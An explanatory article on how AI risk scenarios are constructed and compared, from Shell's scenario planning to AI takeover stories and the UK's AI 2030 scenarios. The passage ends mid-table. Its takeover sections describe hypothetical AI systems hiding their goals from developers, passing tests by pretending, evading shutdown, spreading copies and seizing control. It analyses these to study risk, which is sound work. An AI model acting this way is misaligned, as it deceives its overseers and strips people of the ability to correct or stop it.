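# How AI risk scenarios are constructed, reused and compared across studies

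## What an AI risk scenario is, and how studies come to share one

An AI risk scenario is a structured account of one way AI development could end in serious harm, or come close to it. Researchers, governments and companies write them because the events they worry about have no close precedent. For example, nobody has statistics on what happens once machines outperform people at most work. Readers can follow a scenario from the present onward and ask at each point what would have to be true and who could still act. Writing a scenario does not mean claiming that the events will happen.

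Many authors take a plot, an assumption or a whole set of scenarios from earlier work. Two reports may therefore agree about the future because their authors reached the same view separately, or because both drew on the same older text. Readers first need some vocabulary to tell these cases apart.

### Forecasts, scenarios and sets

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects AI systems to automate AI research might say there is a 40 per cent chance that they will do most of the research at at least one leading AI company by the end of 2030 (these figures are invented). Over many such claims, a forecaster builds up a record that others can score.

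A scenario presents the same idea as a series of events. A company lets its AI system write code and run experiments. The next model arrives in half the usual time, and the company lets it choose the experiments too. The staff can no longer read all the results. A close rival drops its own checks to keep up, and a flaw that a slower team would have noticed passes from one model to its successor. This causal sequence is the storyline, and a storyline shared by many texts becomes a narrative. The steps in a storyline have no probabilities attached. Critics would ask whether each step could follow from the one before, and whether the people involved have reasons for what they do.

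A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together for contrast, such as the UK government's AI 2030 scenarios. For example, the first storyline could be published with two others. In one, automation begins in the same way, but a chip shortage holds research to a modest pace. In the other, governments license the largest experiments and the rivals slow down together. Comparing the three shows that the first storyline assumed chips would be plentiful and nobody with authority would step in.

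The literature on scenario planning has many definitions of its own. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept the 77 that defined the term, and counted their words. They combined the most common words into a composite definition, in which a scenario lies in the future, concerns outside forces, is possible and plausible, has the form of a story, and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Words about sets and alternatives made up only about a fifth of the vocabulary they analysed, so there is some justification for calling a single account a scenario too. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, warns against calling any description of an alternative future a scenario. A table of AI capabilities in 2035 would not qualify under its narrower definition,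 because it has no story.

A scenario is integrated when its author works out developments in several domains together, so that each constrains the others. In the example, faster research would require more chips and more electricity, and power stations take years to build. The company needs income to pay for both, and that income depends on customers whose workers may be losing their jobs and voting for restrictions. Adding a paragraph on electricity at the end does not make a scenario integrated unless the author also lets the shortage slow the research.

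### Where the practice comes from

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant the outline of a play with instructions for the people backstage. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, began using it in the 1950s for his hypothetical accounts of future wars. The magazine *strategy+business* credits the writer Leo Rosten with suggesting the name. In France, Gaston Berger was meanwhile developing *la prospective*, which starts from futures that people want. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, where in 1967 he led an exercise on the world up to the year 2000. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took part. Shell began to try out scenarios in 1971, and the method owes much of its fame to the oil crisis of 1973. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that the planners had prepared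 Shell's management for everything about the crisis except its timing, but he admits that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres really acted on the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, describes the success story as mythologised and presents the scenarios partly as a means of influencing governments and the public. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sort the methods that grew out of this early work into three main schools.

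### Three ways of building a scenario

The oldest way to construct a scenario is to write one continuous storyline. The author starts from the present and works out what happens next and who reacts, until the story reaches some kind of end. AI 2027, a story with dated events and two endings, is an example. This form suits questions about mechanism, because the author has to give every actor a motive and every event a cause. Its drawback is that whenever events could go two ways, the author picks one, and readers may not notice that there was a choice.

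Another way to build scenarios is to start from uncertain factors and combine their possible states. Wack did this at Shell's French subsidiary in 1970. He did not know whether natural gas would be abundant or scarce, or whether France would liberalise its oil market, so he combined the two possible states of each factor into four scenarios. He later concluded that combining the obvious uncertainties had led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. To fix this, he looked first for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, once heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days, so planners do not need a scenario without the flood. Any remaining uncertainty that greatly affects the outcome is a critical uncertainty and should be included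 among the factors.

Two factors fit on a sheet of paper. Morphological analysis extends the procedure to more of them:

1. The analysts choose the factors and list the states that each could take.
2. They form every combination of one state per factor. With *n* factors of *k* states each there are *kⁿ* combinations, so four factors with three states give 81.
3. They go through the states in pairs (54 pairs in this case) and mark those that they judge unable to coexist.
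4. They strike out every combination that contains a marked pair.
5. From the remainder they pick a handful that lie well apart, and write a storyline for each.

Suppose the four factors are the share of AI research that AI systems do, the supply of chips, the strictness of government control and the number of leading developers. If the analysts judge that near-complete automation cannot occur while the supply of chips is shrinking, they remove nine of the 81 combinations. A colleague who expects far more efficient algorithms would keep all nine. The exclusions therefore depend on the analysts' opinions, and anyone who later reuses the remaining combinations also adopts those opinions. Checking only pairs can also miss three states that cannot all occur together, even though any two of them can.

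A consistent combination also needs an explanation. Shell's planners made their real progress when they examined the oil-producing countries one by one. From an oil company's point of view, Saudi Arabia should have been pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But its government could not have spent the income well, and money in the bank would lose value to inflation while oil in the ground would not. As Wack observed, no exporting country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the proceeds. Geology, public finance and politics together ruled out a growth in supply that much of the company was still planning for. The planners found this through integration; three separate trend lines would not have shown it.

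The remaining way is to adapt earlier work. An author takes an existing scenario or set of scenarios, changes the period, country or question, and develops the new version.

### What authors borrow, and what comes with it

Reuse can mean taking a storyline, part of one, or a whole set, and the early years at Shell include an example of each.

Around 1971 Wack's group drew up four scenarios for the world oil market. The first reused an existing storyline, a future without surprises that was "virtually lifted whole" from the company's older forecasting system. Wack thought such futures rarely happen, but he wanted this one included because managers tend to reject a whole set of scenarios if they find nothing familiar in it.

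A new set of scenarios may reuse something as small as a date. In all four scenarios, the producing countries would raise their tax take at a renegotiation due in 1975. In their next set, dated September 1972, the planners reused 1975 as the year when supply would be disrupted in the group of scenarios they considered most likely. Supply was actually disrupted in the autumn of 1973.

Kahn's exercise had produced essentially two futures, a "standard" world of free trade and harmony and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and heavy state direction. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell adopted these two as its whole set of scenarios and renamed the first the Belle Epoque. Climate researchers share a common set of scenarios on a far larger scale with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines of world development to 2100. They are a baseline set meant for many users,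 who add the detail for their own fields.

In the AI example, one author might borrow the plot in which automated research advances faster than people can supervise it, another only the assumption that research speed doubles, and a third the whole set of contrasting futures. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) adds that scenarios developed with experts' help can also be shared as templates for role-play games, in which specialists and lay people explore the story together.

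Sharing scenarios has practical benefits. If two teams use the same set and one changes only the assumption about chips, any difference between their results comes from that change. Reusing scenarios also saves work. Wack's French team found that describing four scenarios in as much detail as a normal company plan would almost quadruple the work. Critics of an older scenario may also have already found its weak steps, although their criticism mostly tests whether the story is coherent, not whether events will follow it.

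Errors spread the same way, as the date of 1975 did. An error shared by every scenario in a set is especially hard to spot, because comparing the scenarios won't reveal it. Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence when they share a source. If ten reports describe automated research escaping supervision, but nine took the storyline from the tenth, they amount to little more than one judgement, since the nine add only that their writers found the story credible enough to use. Avin makes a related point about surveys of experts, whose estimates could all be flawed in the same way.

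Scenario collections can also leave out important futures. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, Shell's scenario archives contain almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and the planners do not seem to have used scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. This omission cannot simply be attributed to the borrowed starting point, but it shows how long a gap can last in a series of scenarios, even among professional planners. For AI, Avin worries that popular fiction can anchor people to implausible stories and crowd out less dramatic ones, and that attention swings between utopia and catastrophe while the large range of possibilities in between goes unexplored. He therefore suggests judging the whole collection of AI narratives to see whether some of them dominate "without sufficient warrant". This is harder than judging each narrative separately, because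 even a sound one can get too much attention.

### Improbable scenarios and the price of detail

An unlikely scenario can still be worth writing. In *Anticipating futures*, a review across many disciplines, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) advise planners to choose scenarios that cover the full range of what is possible, including speculative and improbable ones. One reason is that even a small chance of a very large loss can justify preparation. Another is that an improbable scenario can reveal beliefs that people hold because they are comfortable.

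Shell's planners wrote a scenario for that purpose in 1972. Managers saw continued growth in oil supply as the normal future, so the planners spelled out what it would require and called the result the "three-miracles" scenario. Exploration would have to succeed in every oil province at once. All the major producing countries would have to be willing to deplete their reserves as fast as consumers wanted. And since no spare capacity would be left, there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unusual peak in demand. Wack reports that seeing these conditions written out forced the managers to realise how disruptive the coming change would be.

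For the first miracle, Shell's exploration staff gave each province on its own a 30 per cent chance of yielding the necessary reserves, but only a very small chance that all of them would. If there had been just three provinces, with independent chances, the probability of all three succeeding would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. In general, the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The second factor is at most 1, so adding B to a story can never make it more probable, and nearly always makes it less so. A story of five steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of about 33 per cent, and a story of ten such steps has a probability of about 11 per cent.

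Readers tend to judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler version of it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Details such as a name, a month and a tense meeting in a laboratory make a story easier to picture, and what is easy to picture seems likely. Scenario writers can hardly avoid encouraging this error, because vividness is one of their aims. Townend and colleagues argue that narratives about the future work by placing the audience inside that future.

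The rule is not evidence against the general event that a scenario illustrates. Automated research could escape supervision in a company or a state laboratory, after a race between rivals or through carelessness, and its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of every mutually exclusive route. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gets 11 per cent has therefore estimated only one path, and the overall danger may be much greater. Equally, a gripping story gives readers no reason to think the event more likely than they did before, unless they learn something new from its steps.

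## AI takeover stories and the variables used to tell them apart

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable to humans make the most consequential decisions. For years, most people who wrote about it imagined a single machine that becomes more capable than its makers and defeats everyone else. Since the late 2010s, researchers have written other scenarios. Readers can't easily tell which of them describe different dangers and which retell the same danger in a new setting, so several groups have tried to sort them.

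### One system, very fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the single-machine storyline in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Two summaries of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, written for an online reading group, and a blog post that shares the book's title, *Superintelligence* (2020), set out its phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help to improve itself. At first they still do most of the work.
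2. The AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement. Each gain makes the next one easier, and the result is an intelligence explosion that leaves the AI far more capable than any human.
3. The AI works out a plan for its long-term goals. It may hide its intentions, because programmers who knew them would shut it down.
4. Once nobody can stop it, the AI has no more need of secrecy and pursues its goals openly.

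After the explosion the AI may have what Bostrom calls superpowers, such as hacking, social manipulation, technology research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He does not claim to know which means the AI would use, but he thinks the general outcome is predictable, provided that the AI has no intellectual peers and nobody arranged effective safety measures in advance. The story therefore depends on a fast explosion, because slower progress would give rivals time to build peers and developers time to notice trouble.

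### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposes that companies and governments adopt AI widely before anything goes badly wrong, and he describes two problems that could follow.

Part I is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at tasks where trial and error works, so it widens the gap between goals people can measure and goals they care about. People therefore give their AI systems proxies, such as profit in place of value to customers and reported crime in place of actual crime.

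At first this goes well enough. When a proxy produces something bad, people notice and repair it. But as the economy grows more complicated, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning and need automated trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. Police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them. Advisers manipulate investors into thinking that their money has changed the world. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Since people really are getting richer, intellectuals can argue in good faith about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

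Part II adds systems whose goal is influence itself. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies (ways of responding to situations) and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that aims at influence will score well, since pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence while they are in charge. Testers cannot easily weed out such policies, because a test that rewards seeming well-behaved also rewards policies that are only pretending. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. It might be common, because many different goals would make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. It might be rare, because training changes policies gradually and might get the goal roughly right before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to pay off.

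In Christiano's "going out with a bang" scenario, the first failures are small. An automated company might disappear with its investors' money, for example. If people handle such incidents well, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them into stronger action. Eventually society relies on its machines so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few systems stop behaving as intended, which makes the shock worse. Others follow because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperation. This leaves influence-seeking systems that humans probably cannot remove. Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

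His departure from Bostrom depends on the speed of progress. He writes that if progress were fast enough, the same two problems would arise within one laboratory, and his expectations would move back towards the stereotype.

### Seven stories on three variables

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven stories, including Bostrom's and both parts of Christiano's, and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, meaning how the systems' goals go wrong. In an outer alignment failure, developers train a system on a badly chosen objective and the system pursues it. In an inner alignment failure, the system picks up some other goal during training.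 For example, a policing system trained to lower the number of reported crimes has an outer failure if it hides crimes to do so, and an inner failure if it lowers the number only so that nobody switches it off.

| Story | Speed | Who takes over | Goals | When control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version (Bostrom's type) | Sudden | One system | A badly chosen training objective | At the intelligence explosion |
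| Brain in a box, inner version | Sudden | One system | An accident of training | At the intelligence explosion |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Sudden, over months | Many systems | Maximum production (outer) | When the systems' factories are too well defended |
| What failure looks like, Part I (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Measurable proxies (outer) | At no single point |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | A world that looks good to human judges (outer) | When the systems can control what their sensors show |
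| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many systems | Maximum production (outer) | When humans cannot stop them using up vital resources |
| What failure looks like, Part II (Christiano) | Gradual | Many systems | Influence, by accident of training (inner) | During a crisis, when many systems fail together |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Gradual | One system out of many | Either kind | When one system pulls far ahead |

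Three variables with two values each give eight combinations, and these stories cover seven. In the missing combination, capabilities jump suddenly and many systems take over with accidental goals. Three of the stories share the combination of gradual progress, many systems and an outer failure.

Those three are variants of one mechanism. Clarke and Martin compare the training objective to a window through which a system views the world, which is wider when the objective covers more measures. In Part I, the objective covers so many that the systems could hardly cause extinction without lowering their own scores. Clarke and Martin guess that there is an even chance of some humans being left alone, though without power. The objective is narrower in Christiano's later story, where a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Engineers respond by adding better sensors,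 which works until the systems find it easier to take over the sensors. In Andrew Critch's Production Web, the objective covers only output, and keeping humans alive reduces it. With a narrower objective, humans lose control earlier and see more accidents along the way.

Flash Economy is a faster version of Production Web. The story by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, starts in a world like Christiano's and ends near Bostrom's, when one system spends more on improving itself than any other does. Clarke and Martin doubt that the two brain-in-a-box versions would play out differently, since either machine would seize control before they could diverge. The seven stories therefore rely on roughly three mechanisms: self-improvement beyond anyone's reach, optimisation of poor proxies, and influence-seeking that ends in a joint failure.

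A follow-up to the comparison shows that sudden and gradual takeover stories depend on different assumptions. In a sudden takeover nobody has time to react, so the author does not need to explain why people failed to. In a gradual one, companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years, sometimes through a string of accidents, and the author has to explain why. The usual explanation is competition, since whoever stops loses money or power to those who continue. One objection is that countries did not go on using nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered an advantage, and that worsening accidents would likewise stop deployment. Anyone who turns to the gradual stories because an intelligence explosion seems far-fetched therefore avoids a strong claim about technology but has to make one about institutions.

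Rating a story on these variables takes judgement. For Christiano's later story, the original comparison concludes that competitive pressure must be somewhat higher than in Part I, or progress faster, because the story has more accidents, which give people more reasons to stop. The follow-up rates the pressure lower than in Part I because people in the story coordinate so much on repairs. Christiano's text leaves both readings defensible.

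### What 75 researchers thought likely

A comparison of storylines does not reveal how many people believe them. In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett put that question to 135 researchers, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy and among independents. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56 per cent. Earlier surveys, some of which the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* summarises, had asked experts how likely a catastrophe was. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) took the catastrophe as given and asked which route would have led there. It offered five:

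- "Superintelligence": a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Part II of *What failure looks like*: many systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically.
- Part I: systems pursue easily measured goals and humans permanently lose some influence, without either of the routes above.
- War: humans fight a war that developments in AI made possible or worse.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

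Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios", which received a median of 20 per cent and a mean of 25 per cent. Each of the five routes had a median between 10 and 12.5 per cent and a mean between 15 and 18 per cent. (Medians need not add up to 100.)

Respondents disagreed a great deal despite these similar averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 per cent each. Estimates for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 for random answers to 6 for certainty about the odds of a fair dice roll.

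No single story dominated, but the median respondent gave "Superintelligence" and the two parts of *What failure looks like* a combined 50 per cent. Clarke and Martin used the results to estimate how much of the researchers' concern their seven stories covered. They report means of 16 per cent for "Superintelligence", 16 for Part II and 18 for Part I, or 49 per cent when combined before rounding. Some people who chose "other" had described variations on these stories. If all of them had, coverage would have reached about 75 per cent, so Clarke and Martin put the true figure between 50 and 75, probably nearer 50. Their breakdown also gives war and misuse 26 per cent together, although the survey's own means are at least 15 per cent each, so the figures are accurate to within a few points at best.

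The survey's organisers remark that "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the other routes, although respondents did not consider it more likely. This is close to the imbalance Avin warned about. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of "Superintelligence", although the organisers point out that these respondents may simply have come to expect some other disaster first.

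The questionnaire's design may explain some of this pattern. The organisers chose the five named routes because they were already the most prominent, so the survey was unlikely to find that a neglected story was the most popular. The mean for each named route was within two points of 16.7 per cent, which is what someone with no opinion would give each of the six options by dividing 100 per cent evenly. Two of the routes came from Christiano's article, and together they received 34 per cent; the article might have received less as a single option. Respondents could give weight to an unnamed scenario only if it occurred to them, and most of the scenarios they described under "other" had never appeared in public.

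The wording also caused confusion. The organisers had defined an AI catastrophe broadly enough to include disasters that a well-designed AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war in a world where nobody ever built such an AI. At least one respondent was unsure whether to count these cases, and the organisers agreed that they should have made this clear.

A larger survey published in June 2026 used a different kind of list, made up of 24 domains of risk, according to the announcement *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries. Ranking domains shows which harms worry people, but not what sequence of events they expect to cause those harms.

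### DeepMind's ten threat models

In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how a risk would come about. According to Rohin Shah's definition, quoted on LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* page, it ideally combines a development model, which explains how people arrive at artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a risk model, which explains how AGI leads to catastrophe. Bostrom and Christiano focus mostly on the risk model. In November 2022, DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed ten threat models, several of which describe the training process in detail. The team's *Threat Model Literature Review* discusses them one at a time, and DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* sorts them by technical cause and by the path to disaster.

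The two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, are close to the outer and inner failures above. In specification gaming, the training data reward outputs that a competent and well-meaning AI would not have chosen. In goal misgeneralisation, the system encounters situations unlike its training data and competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Both can happen in one story. Disaster comes about through either misaligned power-seeking, where a system gathers power because power helps achieve almost any goal, or complicated interactions among many systems that society depends on and cannot easily stop.

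Eight of the ten models followed the power-seeking path. Five of those, including Part II of *What failure looks like*, combined both technical causes; two relied mainly on goal misgeneralisation, and one on specification gaming. The other two models, Critch's Production Web and Christiano's Part I, followed the path through interactions between many systems. The team found no model that combined such interactions with goal misgeneralisation, and suggested that someone write one. Clarke and Martin's grid has a similar gap, since many systems with accidental goals appear there only in a gradual story. Such gaps can mean that the combination makes no sense or that nobody has worked on it yet.

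The team then agreed on the route it thought most likely if misaligned AI caused a catastrophe. In this model, developers scale up the kind of AI they already have and refine it with human feedback, without needing many more fundamental breakthroughs. Some of the feedback is wrong, and the system's goals also generalise badly. It learns to choose between plans by judging their results against a measure that nobody intended. It seeks power but behaves well under supervision, so the developers do not catch it. Methods for looking inside the system are too weak to help, and important people do not understand the warning signs. Of the ten models, an account by the researcher Ajeya Cotra came closest to this.

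DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers agreed about the source of the risk more than their arguments suggested. This conclusion has some merit, but the eight models out of ten that support it are not independent. The team sampled from the most popular writings about technical causes and excluded disasters caused by bad human decisions, such as war and misuse. Shah, a team member, first published his own model in the review. The reviewers also noted that Joe Carlsmith's report, one of the five that combine both causes, includes many other threat models.

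The count depends on how the reviewers treated Part I of Christiano's article. The article is unclear about whether the AI systems there seek power, but his later comments suggest that he thought they did. A summary of the discussion under the article includes the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*. The reviewers analysed a version without power-seeking because it differed most from the other models. If they had followed Christiano's apparent intention, the count would have been nine out of ten.

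They also identified weak points, asking why governments in Part II would not simply keep humans in charge of military decisions, and whether the society run on proxies in Part I would be much worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials. A later guide, *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, calls the classification inadequate because it misses differences between the technical causes in some of the models. Later authors have still reused the classification. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* lists both the DeepMind review and Clarke and Martin's comparison among its sources. Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute are still collecting documents for *Solving the Right Problem*, a much wider systematic review.

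### Two stories from 2025

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) follows a model called U3 at a fictional American company. The company uses U3 to automate its research, and progress speeds up. U3 acquires goals its developers did not intend and hides them, and the developers can no longer follow its reasoning. Copies of U3 spread beyond the company's control, and it eventually attacks humanity with biological weapons.

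By Clarke and Martin's variables, Clymer's story is a fast takeover by one system with an inner alignment failure. It goes through all of Bostrom's phases in the same order. Its account of AI development is new, starting from the language models and training methods of early 2025 and giving the company commercial reasons for each step. One ending of AI 2027, published two months later, has a similar outline. The number of systems is harder to classify, because U3, the AI in Clymer's story, runs as a vast number of copies in parallel. "One system" here means that the copies share a goal, and whether they would keep sharing it is a question that hardly arises with Bostrom's single machine.

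*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes humans losing control without any one actor seizing it. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and people lose the bargaining power that came from their labour. A government that draws its revenue from automated firms and relies on automated security forces needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to listen to them. AI systems also produce a growing share of the culture through which people might have formed an objection. Each change makes the others easier, and eventually humans can no longer reverse them.

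Much of this comes from earlier work. Part I already described the slow loss of human control, the real prosperity and the penalty for any state that slows down. Critch had argued that competition can lead to the same outcome whichever companies and machines take part. Kulveit and colleagues add the explanation that institutions served people because they needed people. Once that need is gone, economies and states could stop serving people even if no machine ever deceives its owner.

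Critch's story is classed as "gradual" and as involving "many systems", but its alignment variable has no clear value. Each AI might do exactly what its user asks, and the failure would lie in the economy or the state as a whole, neither of which had a training objective. By the strict definition, this may not count as a takeover, since the systems need no undesirable goals of their own. According to DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review*, commenters on the story thought that such failures would no longer threaten humanity's existence once each AI was reliably aligned with its user, presumably because people with loyal and very capable advisers would see the danger and act. The counter-argument is that seeing the danger does not help an owner who would lose the company by acting alone. Which side is right depends on whether people can coordinate, and none of Clarke and Martin's three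 main variables measures that.

Related accounts move further away from takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, involving an overt takeover, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political structures until they pass critical thresholds. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales describes a catastrophe driven by several interacting crises. The classification in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly allows for risks that involve many agents or no agency. Gradual disempowerment is now familiar enough that an MIT course outline, *Week 4*, lists it beside bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. The 2020 survey had no separate option for it, so respondents who feared it would have had to choose between Part I and "other".

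## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios and their 2026 update

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and runs a foresight team, has written scenarios to help ministers plan schools, hospitals and defence without knowing what AI will be able to do. In 2023 it built five scenarios for the year 2030, and in June 2026 it replaced them with an updated five. Most are about jobs, trade, crime and international rivalry, and only part of the material covers AI takeover. The office offers none of them as a forecast. Both editions score each scenario from 1 to 5 on a handful of factors, so readers can see what changed when the office reused its own scenarios.

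### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science worked quickly on its first set of scenarios because it wanted them to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. Between April and September of that year, it had consulted over 50 experts for a paper on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It drew on more than 70 experts from universities, companies and government for the scenarios themselves, published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

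Sources give conflicting dates for the AI 2030 Scenarios report. Its cover is dated January 2024, while its web page is labelled "Updated 28 April 2025". Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report* gives 28 April 2025 as the publication date, and the foreword to the 2026 update also gives April 2025. But in the PDF of the update, the Government Office for Science lists an annex on changes "since the April 2024 report", which matches neither date and is probably a mistake. Most likely the office did the work in 2023, finished the text in January 2024 and published it on 28 April 2025. Some of the evidence dated from October 2023, so it was about 18 months old at publication.

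The team began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Developments that the team considered fairly certain, such as further improvement of frontier models, formed the background to every scenario, much like Wack's predetermined elements. The team then gave each critical uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, these were control by a few large companies and a market of start-ups and open-source developers. The team admitted that two outcomes per factor was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but using only two limited the number of combinations to 32 (2⁵).

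The UK team then used morphological analysis, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also combined with expert judgement to build its own scenarios. The team compared each extreme with every extreme of the other four factors, 40 pairs in all, and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. The methodology chapter does not list the removed combinations, but the experts' notes on which outcomes go together can illustrate the step. The experts thought that countries would find it difficult to cooperate if access to AI were uncontrolled. If the analysts treated open access and high global cooperation as incompatible, they would remove all eight combinations that contain both, because the other three factors can combine in 2³, or eight, ways. One of these is a world that also has highly capable AI, good safety and wide use.

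A few such judgements can rule out most combinations. If four excluded pairs link all five factors in a chain, with each pair sharing one outcome with the next, exactly 13 of the 32 combinations remain. The team also ended up with 13, although it may have used other exclusions. It clearly kept some combinations that the experts found unlikely. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access and low capability with open access, yet two of the final scenarios have the opposite pairing.

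Experts then voted on the 13, which helped the team choose five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This criterion is sensible for a set meant to stretch people's thinking, though it doesn't measure how likely the scenarios are. But if voters simply pick the scenarios they find most interesting, the five winners may resemble each other, because diversity depends on the whole set. The methodology chapter doesn't include a tally or list the eight rejected scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell what the vote removed. The result does have a visible gap in global cooperation. Half of the original 32 combinations had a high level of it, but none of the five chosen scenarios scores above 3 for it.

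The storyline for "Unpredictable Advanced AI" shows how the team turned a combination into a sequence of events. Conflict disrupts the chip supply, which slows the large companies. Open-source developers, joined by people who have left those companies, look for designs that need less computing power. Late in the 2020s, they link several narrow systems into highly capable agents that anyone can use. Some users make scientific breakthroughs and others attack public services, and the attacks add to the international tension that had disrupted the chip supply. This is an integrated scenario in the sense used earlier, since politics, technology and crime each change what happens in the others.

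### The five scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They kept the five critical uncertainties from 2023, renamed all of them except capability, and added labour displacement as a sixth. Labour displacement had been part of the use uncertainty in 2023, but a country can use AI everywhere and still keep most people in work. They also moved constraints such as shortages of data and computing power from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty.

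The scenarios follow three trajectories of AI capability to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by then. If it continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Two scenarios share the slow trajectory. In Slow Burn, investors lose confidence in 2028, many start-ups collapse, and organisations use AI widely but give it little autonomy. Economic growth barely rises, few people lose their jobs, and defences against AI-enabled crime mostly hold. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best commercial ones. Businesses, criminals and hostile states all gain cheap and useful tools. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

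The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios assume the same level of AI capability, enough to automate most tasks that a remote worker could do. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of this work. Firms use AI to produce more, wages rise, and workers spend the extra money in the rest of the economy. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control the leading systems, and British firms replace staff so fast that only half of those displaced find new jobs. The others spend less, much of the profit goes abroad, and the British economy grows more slowly despite its productive machines. Because capability is the same in both scenarios, the different outcomes depend on employers, markets and international relations.

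Take-Off is the only scenario on the fastest trajectory. In it, AI systems automate AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety. The leading system acquired unintended goals during training and hides them while it gains control of critical systems.

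The table gives the new scenarios' scores. Arrows mark scores that differ from those of the closest 2023 scenario. Labour displacement had no separate score in the 2023 set.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Global cooperation | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 | 1 |
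| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
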